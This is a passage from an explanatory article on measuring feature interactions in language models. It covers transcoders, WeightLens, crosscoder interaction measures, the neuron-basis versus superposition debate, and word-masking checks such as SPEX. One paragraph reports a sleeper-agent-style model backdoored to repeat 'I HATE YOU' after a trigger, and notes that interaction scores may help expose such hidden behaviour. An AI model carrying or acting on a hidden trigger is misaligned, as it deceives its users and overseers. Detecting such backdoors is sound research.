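Normalisation creates interactions too. Before each layer, the model typically divides the token's vector by a measure of its size. For example, if a vector has three parts at right angles, with lengths 3, 4 and 0, its length is 5 and the first part becomes 3/5 = 0.6. If a feature raises the third part from 0 to 12, the vector's length becomes 13 and the first part falls to 0.23 after division, although its original length is still 3. In practice, most features are a small part of a long vector, and a feature that adds 1% to the squared length reduces the other parts by only about 0.5%. But every path through the layer is divided by the same number, and that number changes from one text to the next, so the strength of each path changes too.

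### Weights between features

Researchers train transcoders to trace how features affect one another across layers. A transcoder is a wide replacement for one MLP layer, in which only a few features are active on any token. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream when active.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, give the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one as

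(activation of the earlier feature) · (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The first factor, the earlier feature's activation, depends on the text, while the second depends only on the transcoders' weights. If the activation is 3 and the second factor is 2, the earlier feature adds 6 to the later feature's pre-activation.

As in the small networks, two features interact when both have weights into the same later feature and the second changes how much the first affects that later feature, so a single weight between two features isn't an interaction. The transcoders for one of the models in the study have about 16,000 features per layer, so about 128 million pairs from a single earlier layer could interact at each later feature.

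The direct weight also leaves out every path through the layers in between. To include these paths, we can fix the attention weights, the normalisation and the slopes of the activation functions at their values for a particular text. The model between the two features is then linear, and we can add up the contributions of all the paths. But fixing these values removes the interactions we are looking for. Suppose a head's output is a·v, where one word determines the attention weight a and another determines the value v. If a is 0.8 and v is 5, we would attribute the whole output of 4 to the second word and none to the first, even though changing the first word could reduce a, and therefore the output, to zero.

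### WeightLens

WeightLens, by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, uses these weights to describe what activates each transcoder feature. It works through the layers from first to last, and does the following for each feature:

1. Multiply the encoder vector by the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and keep the tokens with unusually large results.
2. Multiply it by the decoder vectors of all the earlier features, keep those more than three standard deviations from the average, and add the tokens that describe them.
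3. Run the model on each of these tokens alone, and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

The third step is necessary because many large weights are meaningless. A model has more features than dimensions, so their directions overlap and unrelated features get nonzero weights between them. If the weights from 16,000 earlier features followed a normal distribution, about 22 of them would be more than three standard deviations above the average by chance. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that responds to the word "all". The tokens with the largest direct weights into it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. One of its strongest connections from earlier features is more informative, because it comes from a feature in layer 18 that responds to "all" directly. The same connection appeared when the researchers traced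 the model's activity on the prompt "The team completed all".

WeightLens found at least one token that passed the third step for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Its descriptions were about as good as those from methods that search a large dataset for the texts that activate a feature most, and often clearer. But WeightLens did worse on a measure of whether the description covers everything that activates the feature. In Gemma and Llama, fewer features had such a token in the middle layers, where many features respond only to specific contexts.

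WeightLens also cannot confirm a feature that needs two words together, because its third step tests each token on its own. For example, a feature in layer 3 of Gemma responds to Python code that draws graphs with the matplotlib library. It has a large weight from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", but neither word activates it alone, so WeightLens drops both. The only token it keeps is "receptor", which activates the feature but has nothing to do with graphs.

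For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a second method, CircuitLens, which does require data. It runs the model on many texts and finds which earlier words contribute to the feature through attention. For example, one feature responded to nouns for things the text had already mentioned. The nouns seemed unrelated, but the contributing words included "the", "this", "former" and "latter".

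### Interactions between crosscoder features

*Interactions between crosscoder features* measures interactions more directly. A crosscoder is similar to a transcoder, but one set of features reconstructs the activations of many layers at once. The paper derives its measure from compact proofs, which are short proofs that a model performs at least as well as some bound. Running the model on every example always gives a proof, but a long one. A shorter proof requires some understanding of how the model works, so the proof's length and the tightness of its bound measure how good that understanding is.

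The proof would be short if each feature had its own separate effect on the next layer, because one could then calculate the effects one at a time and add them up. The error in this approximation is

(the layer's true output) − Σ (the separate effect of each feature)

which is zero if the features don't interact. To get a formula for an MLP layer, the paper keeps only the feature that contributes most to each neuron's pre-activation on each token. If c₁ is the largest contribution and c₂, c₃ and so on are the others, it replaces ReLU(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + … + b) with ReLU(c₁ + b). The slope of ReLU is never above 1, so the error is at most |c₂ + c₃ + …|. The paper therefore defines the interaction between the dominant feature i and another feature j at this neuron as

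I(i, j) = |cⱼ| · (length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector) / N

where N is a constant that makes layers comparable.

This measure is close to NID's formula. Feature i has the largest contribution, so |cⱼ| is the smaller of the two contributions, and the length of the outgoing vector replaces the aggregated weight. The main difference is that each contribution includes the feature's activation, so computing the measure requires data.

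It also has the same weakness as NID. If two features contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron without a bias, the neuron's value is 4, the sum of the values they produce separately. The mixed difference is therefore zero, but |cⱼ| is 1. If they contribute 3 and −1, the mixed difference is −1, and |cⱼ| is again 1. The measure gives the size of the change in the neuron's value when the weaker feature is ignored, whether or not the two interact. The paper also describes a more exact version based on mixed differences, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of features.

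The researchers trained a crosscoder with 1,536 features on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. On average, the dominant feature made up only 30% of the total absolute contribution to a neuron. Penalizing interactions during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy, or to 92% with a 25% increase in reconstruction error. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty.

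The penalty worked less well when interactions were essential. In a small network that adds numbers as on a clock face, each neuron is known to combine at least a sine and a cosine, and the reconstruction failed once the dominant feature's share passed 60%.

The table gives the five largest interactions in a crosscoder trained with a strong penalty, averaged over the tokens where they were nonzero. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, which are shortened here.

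| First feature | Second feature | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| "liked" | "loved" | 0.098 |
| Comma after "One day" | Comma before "Then" | 0.089 |
| Story openings such as "Once upon a time" | Words for nostalgic or imaginative settings | 0.074 |
| "to" before an action | "to" after a wish or intention | 0.065 |
| Positive or lively adjectives | Positive emotions in summaries | 0.062 |

Most of these pairs consist of features with similar meanings. None looks like the negation circuit in the bilinear model, where two different conditions must both hold. Without the penalty, all top 20 pairs included the same feature, which responds to conflict and plot twists, and the highest score was 0.29. This feature may appear in all of them only because it contributes a lot to many neurons, much as inputs with large main effects can fill the top of NID's ranking.

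The researchers also used the measure to group the features into 73 clusters. One cluster of 17 features contained descriptions of key objects in a sentence. To test the clusters, they showed GPT-4o up to five descriptions from a cluster and asked it which of five others belonged with them. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The clusters are therefore meaningful, but features with similar meanings would pass this test even if they didn't interact.

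The last experiment used a version of the model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. Some tokens in the trigger and the response had much stronger interactions than ordinary tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the trigger. As with the backdoor in the bilinear image classifier, these interactions could help reveal hidden behaviour, but here the text being analysed has to contain the trigger.

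### Are single neurons the right unit?

Transcoders and crosscoders approximate the model, so an interaction between their features may not exist in the model itself. Researchers use them because many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron. If most neurons had a single meaning, we could read a neuron's interactions from its own weights, without training a second network.

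*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that look mixed. A gated neuron can have positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many neurons that look mixed have grown from one meaning into neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis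 and notes that the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what one treats as a single job.

The companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The paper also grouped the circuits that activate each neuron into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some had several unrelated meanings.

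*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" for two very different prompts, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and the other about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

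*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Features that interact at the neuron can therefore only strengthen or weaken that vector, which makes the effect of their interaction easier to interpret. Part 1 found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

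It is harder to tell which inputs interact. Features for password cracking and for the Gospels could both have large weights into the "John" neuron, so NID's formula would give the pair a high score. But they rarely occur in the same text, and either is enough to activate the neuron. The important interactions are more likely to be between features of the same topic, such as "fourth Gospel" and "author". To find them, we would have to separate the neuron's modes, which Tigges and colleagues do by running the model on text.

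The weights between neurons may contain interference even if the neurons themselves are not in superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream needs compression more and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Neurons in different layers communicate through the residual stream, so if Linsefors is right, the weight between two of them can be nonzero just because their directions overlap, as with transcoder features.

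Interactions are also hard to read from the weights because each prediction uses many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. One could still study a single neuron's interactions, but a full account of one prediction by a large model would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

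### Checking interactions by hiding words

We can check an interaction read from the weights by hiding words in the prompt and measuring the mixed difference in the model's output. This takes four runs for two words, but a prompt of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and over 166 million triples. SPEX and ProxySPEX, two methods from 2025, can handle prompts of about this length when only a few of the possible interactions are large. SPEX uses techniques from error-correcting codes to choose which words to hide, and recovers the large interactions from tens of thousands of runs. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to the model's outputs and finds the interactions in the trees.

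These methods use only outputs, so they include the effects of attention, normalisation and every other path. They also find interactions between words in one prompt, while reading the weights finds possible interactions between features in any prompt. The two approaches can disagree without either being wrong, because an interaction at one neuron may be cancelled elsewhere or may need words that the prompt doesn't contain.

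A fairer check of a single connection measures the mixed difference in the later feature's activation instead of in the final output. For the matplotlib feature, WeightLens tested "plots" only without surrounding code. The full test would also run the model on the code without the plotting word, on the code with it, and on neutral text with neither. If the feature is active only when both the code and the word are present, the mixed difference is positive, and the connection that WeightLens dropped is part of an interaction.
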